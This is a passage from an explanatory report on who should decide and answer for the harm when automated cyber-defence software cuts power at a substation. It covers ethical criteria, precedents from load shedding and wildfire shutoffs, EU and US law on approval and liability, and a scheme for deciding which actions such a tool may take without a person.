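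The distributor's plan therefore fails Hansson's criteria, at least as it stands. All three of the medical practices that Rogers and colleagues examined also failed. In one, which closely resembles lowering a detection threshold, new guidelines reduced the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension. About 80% of the people who were newly diagnosed gained no extra protection against heart disease but suffered the harms of the label, while about 9% benefited overall. Criteria that reject so many ordinary practices may be too strict to use as a pass-or-fail test, and Hansson says little about whether an activity must meet all of them. Rogers and colleagues value them more as a way to raise questions that a tally of costs and benefits leaves out.

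These questions are useful to the distributor because it could change most of the answers. If it gave the woman a battery that lasted longer than any precautionary outage, her extra risk would almost disappear. It could also restore her street first and ask patients' groups about the settings. A few dozen large batteries would probably cost much less than a transformer, so a distributor that won't pay for them is saving money by leaving her at greater risk.

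Leaving the breaker closed also exposes people to risk, from the intruder. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for air-defence systems in populated areas, where debris from a successful interception may land on somebody's house. The danger would not exist without the attacker, but the paper also attributes it to the system, because the designers partly control how much harm the defence does. By the same reasoning, the distributor is answerable for a precautionary outage even when the attack is real. But the distributor isn't free to do nothing, because customers also depend on it for protection.

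### Five candidates for the decision

Understanding the thresholds best and being able to adjust them fastest doesn't give engineers the right to decide how many blackouts other people should put up with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) traces this objection to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and that bodies that can take account of public values should decide how much risk is tolerable.

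Starr himself found the line hard to keep to. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks people normally accept in daily life. For the 20,000 people served by the invented substation, that would permit two deaths a year. At the earlier rough estimate of 0.06 deaths per ten-hour outage, the distributor could cut their power 33 times a year and stay within the limit. Nobody would accept that, so a limit that seemed defensible for one technology can be absurd for another. An average limit also doesn't account for the woman with the ventilator, who would face far more than an average share of the risk.

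The operator on duty may know things that nobody could have put into the settings, such as that a contractor is on site or that the hospital's generator is under repair. An operator can also notice when the situation doesn't resemble anything in the plan. But operators have to decide in a crisis, when stress and too much information make people's attention more selective and their judgement worse, according to research cited in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026). It is also unreasonable to expect somebody to work out at 3 a.m. how to weigh damage to a transformer against harm to a patient. Operators should apply limits that others have set, but have the power to stop an action that looks wrong.

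Senior executives can reduce the risk as well as accept it. They control the money for repair crews, batteries and a better-divided network, any of which might make a dangerous setting unnecessary. They can also be held to account for the whole organisation, whereas an engineer answers only for one system. There is a precedent in military engineering, where the US Department of Defense's safety standard requires the authority that buys a system to accept whatever risk remains after the designers have reduced it, according to Braun and colleagues. However, an executive's company may save its equipment by cutting off other people, and the executive's bonus may depend on that equipment. Braun and colleagues note that the people exposed to a defence system's risks may well not be the people who make decisions about it. An executive is well placed to accept risks to the company, but has a conflict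 of interest over risks to residents.

The main reason to involve a regulator is that it can weigh residents' losses against the power distributor's without gaining from either. It can also apply one limit to every distributor, so that a careful company doesn't lose money to a careless one. But regulators are slow, and they get most of their information from the companies they regulate. If a regulator tried to approve individual thresholds, the approved settings would lag behind current attacks. It would be more sensible for it to limit the harm, for instance by specifying which customers software may never disconnect, or how long it may disconnect others.

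That leaves the people exposed, who know best what an outage would do to them and whose right is at stake. But they can't each have a veto. Hansson points out that if everyone could forbid every risk that others impose, people would block one another's cars and heating, and society would come to a standstill. A majority vote wouldn't work either, because the few people on ventilators would be outvoted. Consultation is more realistic. Rogers and colleagues mention citizens' juries and the Citizens' Council that advised NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, though they doubt that any health system could afford to use such methods for all its decisions. A distributor makes far fewer decisions of this kind, perhaps one or two a year, so it could afford to consult people on each one.

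No candidate is suitable alone, but their weaknesses differ enough that dividing authority among them can work. The regulator should hear from the people exposed, then set a limit on the harm that automated defence may do to outsiders. A senior executive should be the risk owner within that limit, engineers should report what each setting would do, and operators should apply the settings. If no regulator has set a limit, the executive has to decide more than an executive should, and ought to consult residents and the hospital directly. This arrangement is a recommendation, and the law may or may not require it.

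### When nobody is responsible, or the wrong person is

Dividing authority among several people creates a danger that philosophers call the problem of many hands. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) describes how so many individuals contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define the problem more strictly, according to the review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, as one where a group can reasonably be held responsible for an outcome but none of its members can.

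This could happen at the substation. A supplier ships the tool with a threshold of 80, expecting customers to change it. The installer leaves it alone because the contract doesn't mention it. The security manager assumes the threshold has been checked by operations staff, who assume it only affects computers. An executive approves the budget. Then the tool cuts power to a nursing home on a false alarm, and everyone involved can truthfully say they did their job.

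People are generally responsible for harm they helped to cause unless they were forced to do it or could not have known. In this example, almost everybody's excuse is that they did not know. Naming a risk owner in advance makes that excuse much weaker, because one person then has a duty to find out. The owner also needs to be able to see the test results, or they still won't know, and to change the settings, or they are not really making the decision.

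Another failure is for all the blame to fall on whoever was nearest. Madeleine Elish, an American researcher, calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers who were clearing a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained out. The pipes that should have replaced the water couldn't do so because someone had left valves shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators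 had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". Elish agrees that the operators' actions made it worse. But the managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the plant running, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Other people had designed a control room that misled the operators. Those decisions received much less attention, even though the presidential commission described problems throughout the system.

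Elish chose well-known accidents to explain an idea, so her work doesn't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. The idea still applies readily to automated cyber defence. If the distributor's tool asks an operator to confirm an isolation within ten seconds and shows only a score, the operator will probably press "yes". If the alarm turns out to be false, the record will contain the operator's name but not that of the person who set the ten-second limit.

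A badly chosen risk owner can become a crumple zone too. If the distributor names a middle manager who has no budget and can't refuse the project, it has arranged in advance who will take the blame without changing who decides. A useful check is to ask the named person what they would do if they thought the risk was too high. If they could only email somebody else, that other person is the real risk owner.

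### Load shedding: a trigger that nobody approves at the time

Electricity companies already cut off some customers to protect others, in one case automatically. Europe's electricity supply alternates 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). If several power stations fail at once, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, the remaining power stations disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid may fail. To prevent this, relays in substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers within a fraction of a second, which engineers call load shedding. Sharma and Pursiainen consider full automation, with proper safeguards, suitable for preventing such cascades because people are physically too slow.

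In Great Britain, the frequencies that trigger automatic disconnection are set in the Grid Code, the technical rules for companies that use the transmission network. The first stage disconnects about 5% of demand at 48.8 Hz, and further stages follow if the frequency keeps falling. Industry specialists propose changes to the code, and the energy regulator, Ofgem, approves the important ones. Local network companies choose which substations belong to each stage. Nobody approves the disconnection when it happens, but it is much clearer who authorised it than with most security software, and anyone can read the trigger frequencies.

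The scheme protects vulnerable customers less well. A relay cuts off everyone downstream, including the woman with the ventilator, because it can't exempt individual houses. Network companies keep registers of customers with medical needs and warn them about planned work, but a relay trips without warning. She has a better reason to accept this risk than the risk from the distributor's tool, though, because the alternative is a national blackout that would cut her off as well, probably for much longer. Load shedding therefore comes closer to meeting Hansson's criterion, particularly if the outages are short and companies don't always cut off the same neighbourhoods first.

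On 9 August 2019, the British scheme disconnected about 1.1 million customers after a lightning strike and the near-simultaneous loss of an offshore wind farm and a gas power station. Power was back within about 45 minutes. Newcastle Airport lost power, and many trains stopped because their own software reacted badly to the low frequency. Ofgem's report in January 2020 did not object to automatic disconnection in principle, but it found weaknesses in the scheme, which had reduced demand by less than intended, partly because small generators in the disconnected areas also went off. One local company, UK Power Networks, had begun to reconnect customers before the system operator told it to, and agreed to pay £1.5 million. The early reconnection did no harm, but it could have lowered the frequency again.

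During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, grid operators ordered very large power cuts by hand. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied fuel to power stations, which reduced generation further. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and of NERC, the body that writes North American reliability standards, later recommended that companies exempt critical gas facilities from both manual and automatic load shedding. The equivalent mistake in cyber defence would be to isolate a server that the recovery team needs. To list the right exemptions, owners need to know how their systems depend on one another.

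A trigger that has been used for decades may still not suit every event. Automatic load shedding operated during the Iberian blackout of April 2025 but did not prevent the collapse, which began with excessive voltage rather than a shortage of generation.

### Wildfire shutoffs: a company decides and a regulator reviews

In California, electricity companies cut power before dangerous winds arrive, so that a damaged line can't start a wildfire. Unlike load shedding, this is a human decision that may take days. The company sets its own trigger, based on wind and humidity forecasts and measurements of how dry the vegetation is, and a senior manager on duty approves each shutoff. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), sets rules beforehand and judges afterwards whether the company acted reasonably.

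In 2009 the California Public Utilities Commission rejected the first plan to cut power for public safety, from San Diego Gas & Electric, because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs and dangers to its customers. In 2012 the commission confirmed that the company could cut power for this purpose, subject to conditions, and in 2018 it extended similar rules to the other large private power companies. An owner who wants software to open a breaker could reasonably expect to face the same burden of proof.

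Customers who rely on medical equipment can join a programme called Medical Baseline, which gives them extra electricity at a lower price. The power companies must also make extra efforts to warn them about a shutoff, including visiting the house if they don't respond. This helps only people who have enrolled, and a warning doesn't keep a ventilator running, though some customers can also get portable batteries. Within ten working days of each shutoff, the company must publish a report that explains the decision, counts the customers affected and lists the damage crews found on the lines. A branch lying across a dead wire is fairly good evidence that the shutoff prevented a spark, and few companies could produce evidence as persuasive for isolating a computer system.

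In the largest shutoff of October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) cut power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses. The CPUC later penalized PG&E $106 million for its conduct that autumn. The company had given no advance warning to about 50,000 customers and about 1,100 Medical Baseline customers, and its website was largely unusable when people needed it. Separately, in June 2021, the CPUC found that the three largest companies had not done enough to identify and weigh the harm the shutoffs would do to the public. It ordered them to give up the revenue from electricity they didn't sell during future shutoffs until they improved.

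That second criticism bears on who may accept the risk. The companies could describe the fire danger in detail and had a strong financial reason to avoid it, since a company whose line starts a fire may have to pay for the damage. They had much less reason to study what happens to a diabetic whose insulin gets warm. The CPUC's order made the companies bear a small part of the cost of such harm. This arrangement has kept the decision with people who understand the network, but they counted everybody's losses only after the harm had happened and a regulator with the power to penalise them made them do so.

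### Where the comparison fails

PG&E's published limits don't affect the wind, but an intruder can exploit any published trigger or predictable response. For example, an intruder who learned that a tool isolates a gateway after five failed commands could stop at four or deliberately send five.

This affects how the risk owner should reason as well as what to publish. Jeffrey discusses minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought it far too pessimistic for general use, because it treats nature as an enemy trying to hurt whoever is deciding. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise but said that nobody had explained when. It seems likely to be wise when there is a real enemy. Someone who sets a wildfire trigger can rely on averages from past weather, but someone who sets an isolation trigger has to consider how a clever opponent would use it.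 Minimax doesn't always favour inaction, because an intruder can also exploit a tool that never acts. For the distributor, it would tend to favour isolating the gateway over opening the breaker, because an intruder who provokes the isolation can do much less harm at worst.

The evidence differs too. A relay can measure frequency almost exactly, and forecasters can check their wind predictions the next day. An attack has to be inferred from log entries, some of which the intruder may have written. Braun and colleagues call risks from external threats "extremely hard to calculate", because they depend on predictions about what other people will do. A regulator that approves a frequency threshold of 48.8 Hz therefore knows what condition will trigger the action, but a threat score of 80 may mean something different after the system's next update.

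A defence tool would also usually be unable to warn people before it cut their power. California's power companies try to give two or three days' notice of a shutoff, which lets patients charge batteries or leave. Load shedding gives no notice, but it restores most people's power quickly and protects the customers it disconnects from a wider blackout. When a breaker opens on a suspected attack, customers may have no notice and no idea when power will return, and the benefit may go mainly to the company.

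Companies are justified in keeping triggers secret, but they could easily extend that secrecy to everything. An intruder gains little from knowing that a distributor's software is never allowed to disconnect a hospital, that a named executive accepted the remaining risk, or that the tool wrongly isolated systems six times last year. The distributor can publish such facts and show the exact thresholds to the regulator in confidence. If it says that even the existence of automatic disconnection is too sensitive to disclose, the woman with the ventilator hasn't accepted the risk and can't prepare for it by buying a bigger battery.

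## Who answers for the decision in law

Few laws mention automated cyber defence, and none gives a single answer to who is responsible when it cuts off a hospital. Responsibility depends on whether the issue is approval, penalties or compensation. Approval rules name the person or body that must agree to the risk in advance. Penalties apply to an organisation that managed the risk badly, even if nobody was hurt. Compensation rules decide who pays people who were hurt, which may be a company that approved nothing and broke no rule. A distributor's board could satisfy its regulator and still owe a patient money, or be fined for an outage over which no customer can sue.

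Only some of these rules raise the worry, described by Yazdinejad and colleagues, that nobody is accountable when software acts alone. Others apply regardless of who decided at the time, and where fault matters, a court can examine the people who chose the settings. Two harder questions are whether a tool that can open a circuit breaker counts as safety equipment, and whether its supplier's contract leaves the owner with anyone to sue.

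### What a European board must approve

The European Union's main rule on approval is in the NIS2 Directive (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022), which covers larger electricity distributors, hospitals and many other essential services. The EU's legal database lists the directive as in force, but it binds companies only through national laws, and many countries missed the October 2024 deadline for passing theirs.

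In the European Union, Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires "management bodies", usually the board, to approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Board members must also take training. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the organisation breaks its security duties, although countries may keep their own liability rules for public institutions. A city-owned distributor could therefore face different liability rules from a private one.

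An automated defence tool is clearly a cybersecurity measure, so the board has to approve it. It is less clear how much detail the board must approve, and no court appears to have decided whether it must see individual thresholds or lists of permitted actions. A board might approve "endpoint protection" without learning that the product can isolate a control gateway. Article 21 requires organisations to consider the societal and economic impact of incidents when they decide which measures are proportionate, so a board that looked only at the company's own losses would struggle to defend its approval. The safest reading is that the board should approve the limit on harm to customers and let staff work within it.

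Under NIS2, national law must set the maximum fine for the most important organisations at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If other enforcement fails, authorities can also seek to bar a chief executive temporarily from management. NIS2 does not give an injured resident a right to compensation.

### Whether the AI Act treats the tool as a safety component

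The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components used in managing and operating electricity, water, gas and heating supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers of such systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, but that the oversight measures may have to include built-in limits the system can't override. A simple playbook may fall outside these requirements, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

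A supplier of more sophisticated software would probably rely on recital 55 in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The supplier could argue that its tool exists only to stop hackers, and that opening the breaker is just one way it does so.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat the distinction in recital 55 and list cybersecurity monitoring of energy networks as outside the high-risk class. But the system in that example only alerts security staff and operates independently of the technology that controls the grid. The tool at the invented substation, by contrast, acts by itself and has a path to the breaker.

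Another example in the draft is software that predicts outages and warns the control centre, which can then switch loads to prevent them. The European Commission places it outside the high-risk class, partly because it doesn't act on its own and a wrong prediction doesn't cause an outage, whereas a tool that opens a breaker on a false alarm does. The draft also counts a system as a safety component if it protects the infrastructure by triggering a safe stop when a dangerous condition occurs, and opening a breaker to save a transformer looks very much like such a stop.

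A later amendment further weakens the supplier's argument. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency from the class of safety components, but adds that an AI system "shall qualify" as one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on the guidance, likewise concludes that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough, whatever purpose the supplier states. Under settled EU case law, a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so recital 55 offers a supplier little protection if a malfunction could stop a ventilator.

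The supplier could still argue that its system is not high-risk, because the draft guidelines exclude components designed solely to prevent damage "caused by third parties", and an intruder is a third party. But the same draft treats cameras, radar and drone controls that guard an electricity site as high-risk. Those also exist to keep third parties out, so the Commission can't have meant to exclude everything with that purpose. The Commission also wants assessors to take backups into account, so the supplier could point to one that would prevent the harm.

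A better argument is that a power cut only interrupts service. The draft focuses on physical harm to people or property, and in its traffic-management software example, affecting the availability of services isn't enough. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that in May 2026 the Commission noted proposals to widen the infrastructure category to include systems integral to reliability and continuity, which suggests the category doesn't cover them now. Still, an outage on a line that supplies home ventilators could physically harm the people who use them.

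On balance, a tool that can open the breaker probably belongs in the high-risk class, and one that can only isolate an office laptop does not. Gateway isolation is harder to classify, because whether it endangers anyone depends on what else goes wrong while the gateway is isolated. No court has ruled on how to classify any of the three.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines apply the infrastructure category only when the user is a "critical entity" that a national government has designated under a separate directive on resilience. The same tool, controlling the same kind of breaker, would fall outside the category at a distributor without that status. This is convenient for small companies, but a power cut would be just as dangerous for a person on a ventilator.

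Adding a human approval step is unlikely to avoid the rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this doesn't by itself change the system's classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the tool into one program that detects attacks and another that operates the breaker probably won't work either. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the draft also covers linked AI systems whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

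A disclaimer won't settle the matter either if the supplier's marketing encourages the use that the small print forbids. But it could leave the customer responsible for proving the safety of software it can't inspect. A distributor that changes a tool's intended purpose, so that it becomes high-risk, takes over the supplier's legal duties. Under the amended Article 25, the supplier doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not make the system high-risk.

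For now, the classification has no practical consequences. The high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), now gives the date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act will apply to systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A distributor that installs its tool in November 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years. If it counts as a public authority, it has until August 2030. Nobody yet knows whether a new detection model sent out as a routine update counts as a significant design change.

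The guidelines may change too. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the European Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

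### Who accepts the risk in the United States

American federal agencies have the clearest approval rule of any discussed here. Under Special Publication 800-37, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), every federal information system needs an authorising official, a senior government official who decides whether the risk of operating the system is acceptable and signs a document recording the decision. The official must consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency.

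The authorising official may appoint a representative to coordinate the work, read the test reports and negotiate with engineers. The representative may not make the authorisation decision or sign the document, because doing so means accepting the risk. A contractor can't be the authorising official, and both limits keep the decision with someone who can refuse.

But the official authorises a system, not each action it takes. If the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, added a defence tool to a control system, one signature might cover every action the tool can take. An official who didn't ask about circuit breakers could unknowingly accept the risk of opening them. The signature doesn't waive other people's claims, but they would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which protects the government from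 claims over discretionary policy choices. How much outage risk to accept could well be such a choice, though no court appears to have considered one built into a cyber-defence tool.

Most American power companies are private, so the NIST procedure doesn't bind them. Those that run the high-voltage grid must follow NERC's reliability standards, which require each company to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for cybersecurity compliance. That manager can delegate some decisions in writing. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards exclude most local distribution, so a substation supplying a few thousand homes may have no equivalent rule unless a state regulator has written one.

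The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits a company to operate "defensive measures" on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent, despite other laws that might forbid it. Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Anyone relying on it in December 2026 has to check whether Congress renewed it again. A lapse would remove a useful defence for measures that might conflict with laws on interception or computer access, though it wouldn't make it illegal for a company to disconnect its own gateway.

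The Act shields companies from lawsuits over monitoring their systems and sharing information about threats, but not over harm from operating a defensive measure. Its definition of a defensive measure also excludes any measure that makes another party's information system unusable, or substantially harms it, without consent. A customer could argue that a blackout does this to every computer on the line. Congress was probably thinking of companies that hack back at their attackers, and no court seems to have ruled on whether the wording covers a power cut.

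### When a government gives the order

Some governments can take the decision away from the operator. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers serious incidents that an operator is unwilling or unable to deal with. The home affairs minister can authorise a direction that requires the operator to take or stop a specific action. An operator that complies in good faith isn't liable for damages. As a last resort, and with the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, the Australian Signals Directorate can intervene directly in the operator's computers. In Great Britain, section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets ministers direct electricity companies in order to protect installations or reduce the effects of a civil emergency. The US energy secretary can order emergency measures once the president has declared a grid security emergency.

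These powers make it much clearer who accepted the risk, but they are too slow to govern an action that takes seconds. They matter more for later decisions, such as whether a substation stays disconnected. A direction could also conflict with the tool's settings. If a minister orders the distributor to reconnect a gateway and the software isolates it again, the distributor has disobeyed the direction, whatever its staff intended. An operator in a country with these powers therefore needs a way to suspend the automation.

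### What customers can recover after an outage

American utilities seldom pay compensation for outages, because their tariffs, the terms of service that regulators approve, commonly exclude liability for ordinary negligence. Customers have to prove gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and some people can't sue even if they could prove it. During the New York blackout of 1977, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on the dark basement stairs of his building. A jury in another case had already found the power company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent, but in 1985 New York's highest court rejected Strauss's claim because his landlord, not Strauss, bought the electricity for the stairs. The judges wanted to keep the company's liability within manageable limits. A nursing-home resident whose electricity is in the home's name could face the same obstacle.

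Courts have also ruled on deliberate power cuts by companies. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), a customer sought $2.5 billion on behalf of Californians who lost power in 2019 when PG&E shut off lines to prevent wildfires. He argued that the shutoffs were necessary only because PG&E had neglected its lines. The California Supreme Court barred the suit because it would interfere with the state regulator's supervision of shutoffs. A distributor in California might use the same defence if an automated tool cut power, but the defence would be weaker if the regulator had never considered shutoffs in response to a suspected cyber attack.

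Texas customers sued the companies that cut their power on the grid operator's orders during the winter storm of February 2021. In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed their claim of intentional nuisance. It also found that the alleged facts did not amount to gross negligence, but allowed them to revise that claim. Gross negligence in Texas requires an extreme risk and a defendant who knew about it and didn't care. If software had cut the power, a claimant would have to show what the company's managers knew when they approved its settings, because software can't know or care about anything.

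Some European countries have rules that favour customers more than American rules do. In Germany, if an outage causes financial loss, the law presumes that the network operator was at least grossly negligent unless the operator proves otherwise. For property damage, it presumes ordinary negligence and caps compensation at €5,000 per customer if the operator wasn't grossly negligent. The cap doesn't apply to personal injury. If an automated tool opens a breaker, the German distributor therefore has to explain why, whereas in the United States it is up to the customer to find out.

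### The new Product Liability Directive

An injured person in the EU may have a better claim against the supplier. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied on its own.

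Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover a factory's lost production. A patient can claim without having a contract with the supplier, and the supplier can't use a contract to exclude or cap what it owes her. The supplier can't reduce her compensation merely because an intruder also helped to cause the harm.

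She still has to show that the tool was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. This is hard to prove for a detector because some false alarms are normal. The supplier could argue that the product worked normally and the distributor chose a reckless threshold. That argument is much weaker if the threshold was the supplier's own default. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. No court has yet decided whether a false alarm is a defect when the tool's false alarm rate was known and disclosed.

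The distributor could conceivably count as a manufacturer too. In a 2022 case about the French network company Enedis, the EU's Court of Justice held that a distributor that changes the voltage of electricity for final customers is a producer of that electricity. That dispute concerned equipment damaged by excessive voltage, and it seems a stretch to call electricity defective when it was not delivered at all.

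The EU has no matching law on negligence involving AI. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against a careless user of the tool depend on national law.

### What supplier contracts exclude

Security software contracts often exclude safety-critical uses. CrowdStrike's published terms state that its products are not fault-tolerant or intended for hazardous environments, and exclude any installation where a failure could cause death, severe injury or property damage. Microsoft's product terms have a similar clause on "high-risk use", which makes customers responsible for designing their systems so that a product failure doesn't endanger people. An electricity distributor that connects such a tool to a breaker may be using it in a way the contract forbids.

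Most of these contracts also cap damages, commonly at some multiple of the fees paid. Losses can far exceed the cap. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta's claims of gross negligence and computer trespass to go ahead. The judge decided only that Delta had alleged enough to continue, and did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether the cap applies.

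English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error made a council overestimate how many people would pay a local tax, so it set the tax too low. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000, far less than the council had lost. The supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the cap was unreasonable. English law also stops a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, although many international supply contracts are exempt from these controls.

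No reported judgment appears to decide how a hazardous-use exclusion applies to a defence tool that cuts off electricity. A court might treat the exclusion as a fair warning that the distributor ignored. It might also question the supplier's reliance on the exclusion when its own sales staff demonstrated the product on a model substation. Before connecting a tool to physical equipment, a buyer should get the supplier's written agreement that the contract permits that use, and a refusal could indicate how the supplier views the risk.

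### A false alarm opens the breaker

Suppose that in spring 2027 a contractor logs in to the invented substation at an odd hour and the tool opens the breaker. The woman on the home ventilator reaches hospital late and suffers a lasting injury. A factory loses a day's production. The distributor pays for repair crews and settles some claims. The supplier first put the tool on the market in January 2027.

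| Who acts | Against the distributor | Against the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The injured patient | Negligence under national law in the EU; often gross negligence in the US | A product liability claim in the EU that no contract can cap; in the US, state law, where courts disagree about whether software is a product |
| The factory | In Germany, the distributor must disprove gross negligence; in the US, the tariff probably bars the claim unless it proves gross negligence | No claim under the EU directive, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss |
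| The distributor | Not applicable | A contract claim, subject to the cap and the hazardous-use exclusion |
| A regulator | In the EU, possible penalties under NIS2 if the board failed to approve or oversee the tool | No high-risk penalties under the AI Act before December 2027 |

The patient's claim against the distributor would depend on the system's settings. On the figures used earlier, a single alarm was far too weak a reason to open the breaker. If managers had seen those figures and allowed the action anyway, they knew that most such outages would be unnecessary. An internal calculation that left out the harm to customers would greatly help her case. The distributor would have a stronger defence if it had required a second source of evidence, given her a larger battery and rehearsed restoring power quickly. It could then argue that it took the danger seriously but still made the wrong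 decision, which is usually not gross negligence and may not be negligence.

Her claim against the supplier would depend on who chose the threshold and what the supplier had said about using the tool on breakers. She might well sue both companies and leave them to dispute who is liable. If the supplier loses, it may try to recover the money from the distributor under an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover such losses. The distributor could then pay for a defect it had no way to find. Insurance might help, but only if the policy covers physical injury from a cyber-defence action, and many cyber policies exclude bodily injury.

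The factory has the largest loss and, outside Germany, probably the weakest claim. Its best protection is a generator or its own insurance, but it can only choose these if it knows the tool exists.

### Effects across a border

Power networks cross borders, so a breaker that opens in one country can disturb supply in another. International law barely addresses this if the operator is private. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, concludes that a state may lawfully use autonomous cyber tools whose effects stay within its own territory. If they cause effects in another state, their use may breach that state's sovereignty or the rule against intervention, but the threshold is unsettled. He treats the software as a tool people use, so a state can't escape responsibility by blaming the machine. However, Yazdinejad and colleagues expect private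 companies to operate most such systems, and describe a grey zone between the responsibility of states and the liability of operators. In practice, an injured person would bring an ordinary civil claim. Within the EU, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually governs that claim, so a distributor near a border may be liable under the neighbouring country's rules as well as those of its own country.

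## Choosing which actions may run without a person

In the false-alarm example, the injured patient had a strong claim largely because managers had let the system open a breaker in response to a single alarm. They could have ruled that out beforehand. Before a tool goes into service, its owner has to decide whether it may take each possible action alone, may take it only with a person's approval, or should be unable to take it.

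### Sorting the actions

The owner can take each action through six steps.

1. Write down the operation and the equipment together, such as "isolate the control gateway at this substation". "Isolate" by itself is too broad to judge.
2. Assume the alarm is false and estimate the worst harm the action could plausibly do, including harm to people outside the company.
3. Time the rollback in a rehearsal and compare it with how long people can cope. A two-hour rollback is acceptable in a plant that can run by hand for a day, but comes too late in one that can manage for twenty minutes.
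4. Compare how long the attack needs to do its damage with how long a qualified person needs to answer. If the person is faster, the tool can ask.
5. Check whether the evidence behind a typical alarm is strong enough for this action, using the threshold rule (p > C/L).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each state the plant can be in, including the state in which the tool doesn't know what the plant is doing.

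The order of the steps matters because an owner who starts with step 4 will find that some attacks are very fast and may conclude that the tool has to act, whatever the action does. A dangerous action is still unacceptable when an attack is too fast for asking a person to be of any use, so the owner may have to choose a milder action or accept that the tool will do nothing.

| What the owner finds | Permission |
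|---|---|
| A mistake would do little harm, and staff have rehearsed a quick rollback | The tool acts alone |
| A mistake would do moderate harm, the attack is faster than a person, and the evidence passes the threshold | The tool acts alone for a limited time, then a person decides |
| A person can answer in time, or a mistake would harm people outside the company | The tool asks first |
| A mistake could kill someone and no person can check in time, or nobody can say what depends on the equipment | The tool has no access |

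If an action fits two rows, the owner should apply the stricter one. Withholding access is safer than forbidding an action in the settings, because an update can change a setting but can't supply a password the tool never had. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* describes similar advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to give software agents the least access they need, for the shortest time, and to restrict which actions they can take and when.

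### One plant in two states

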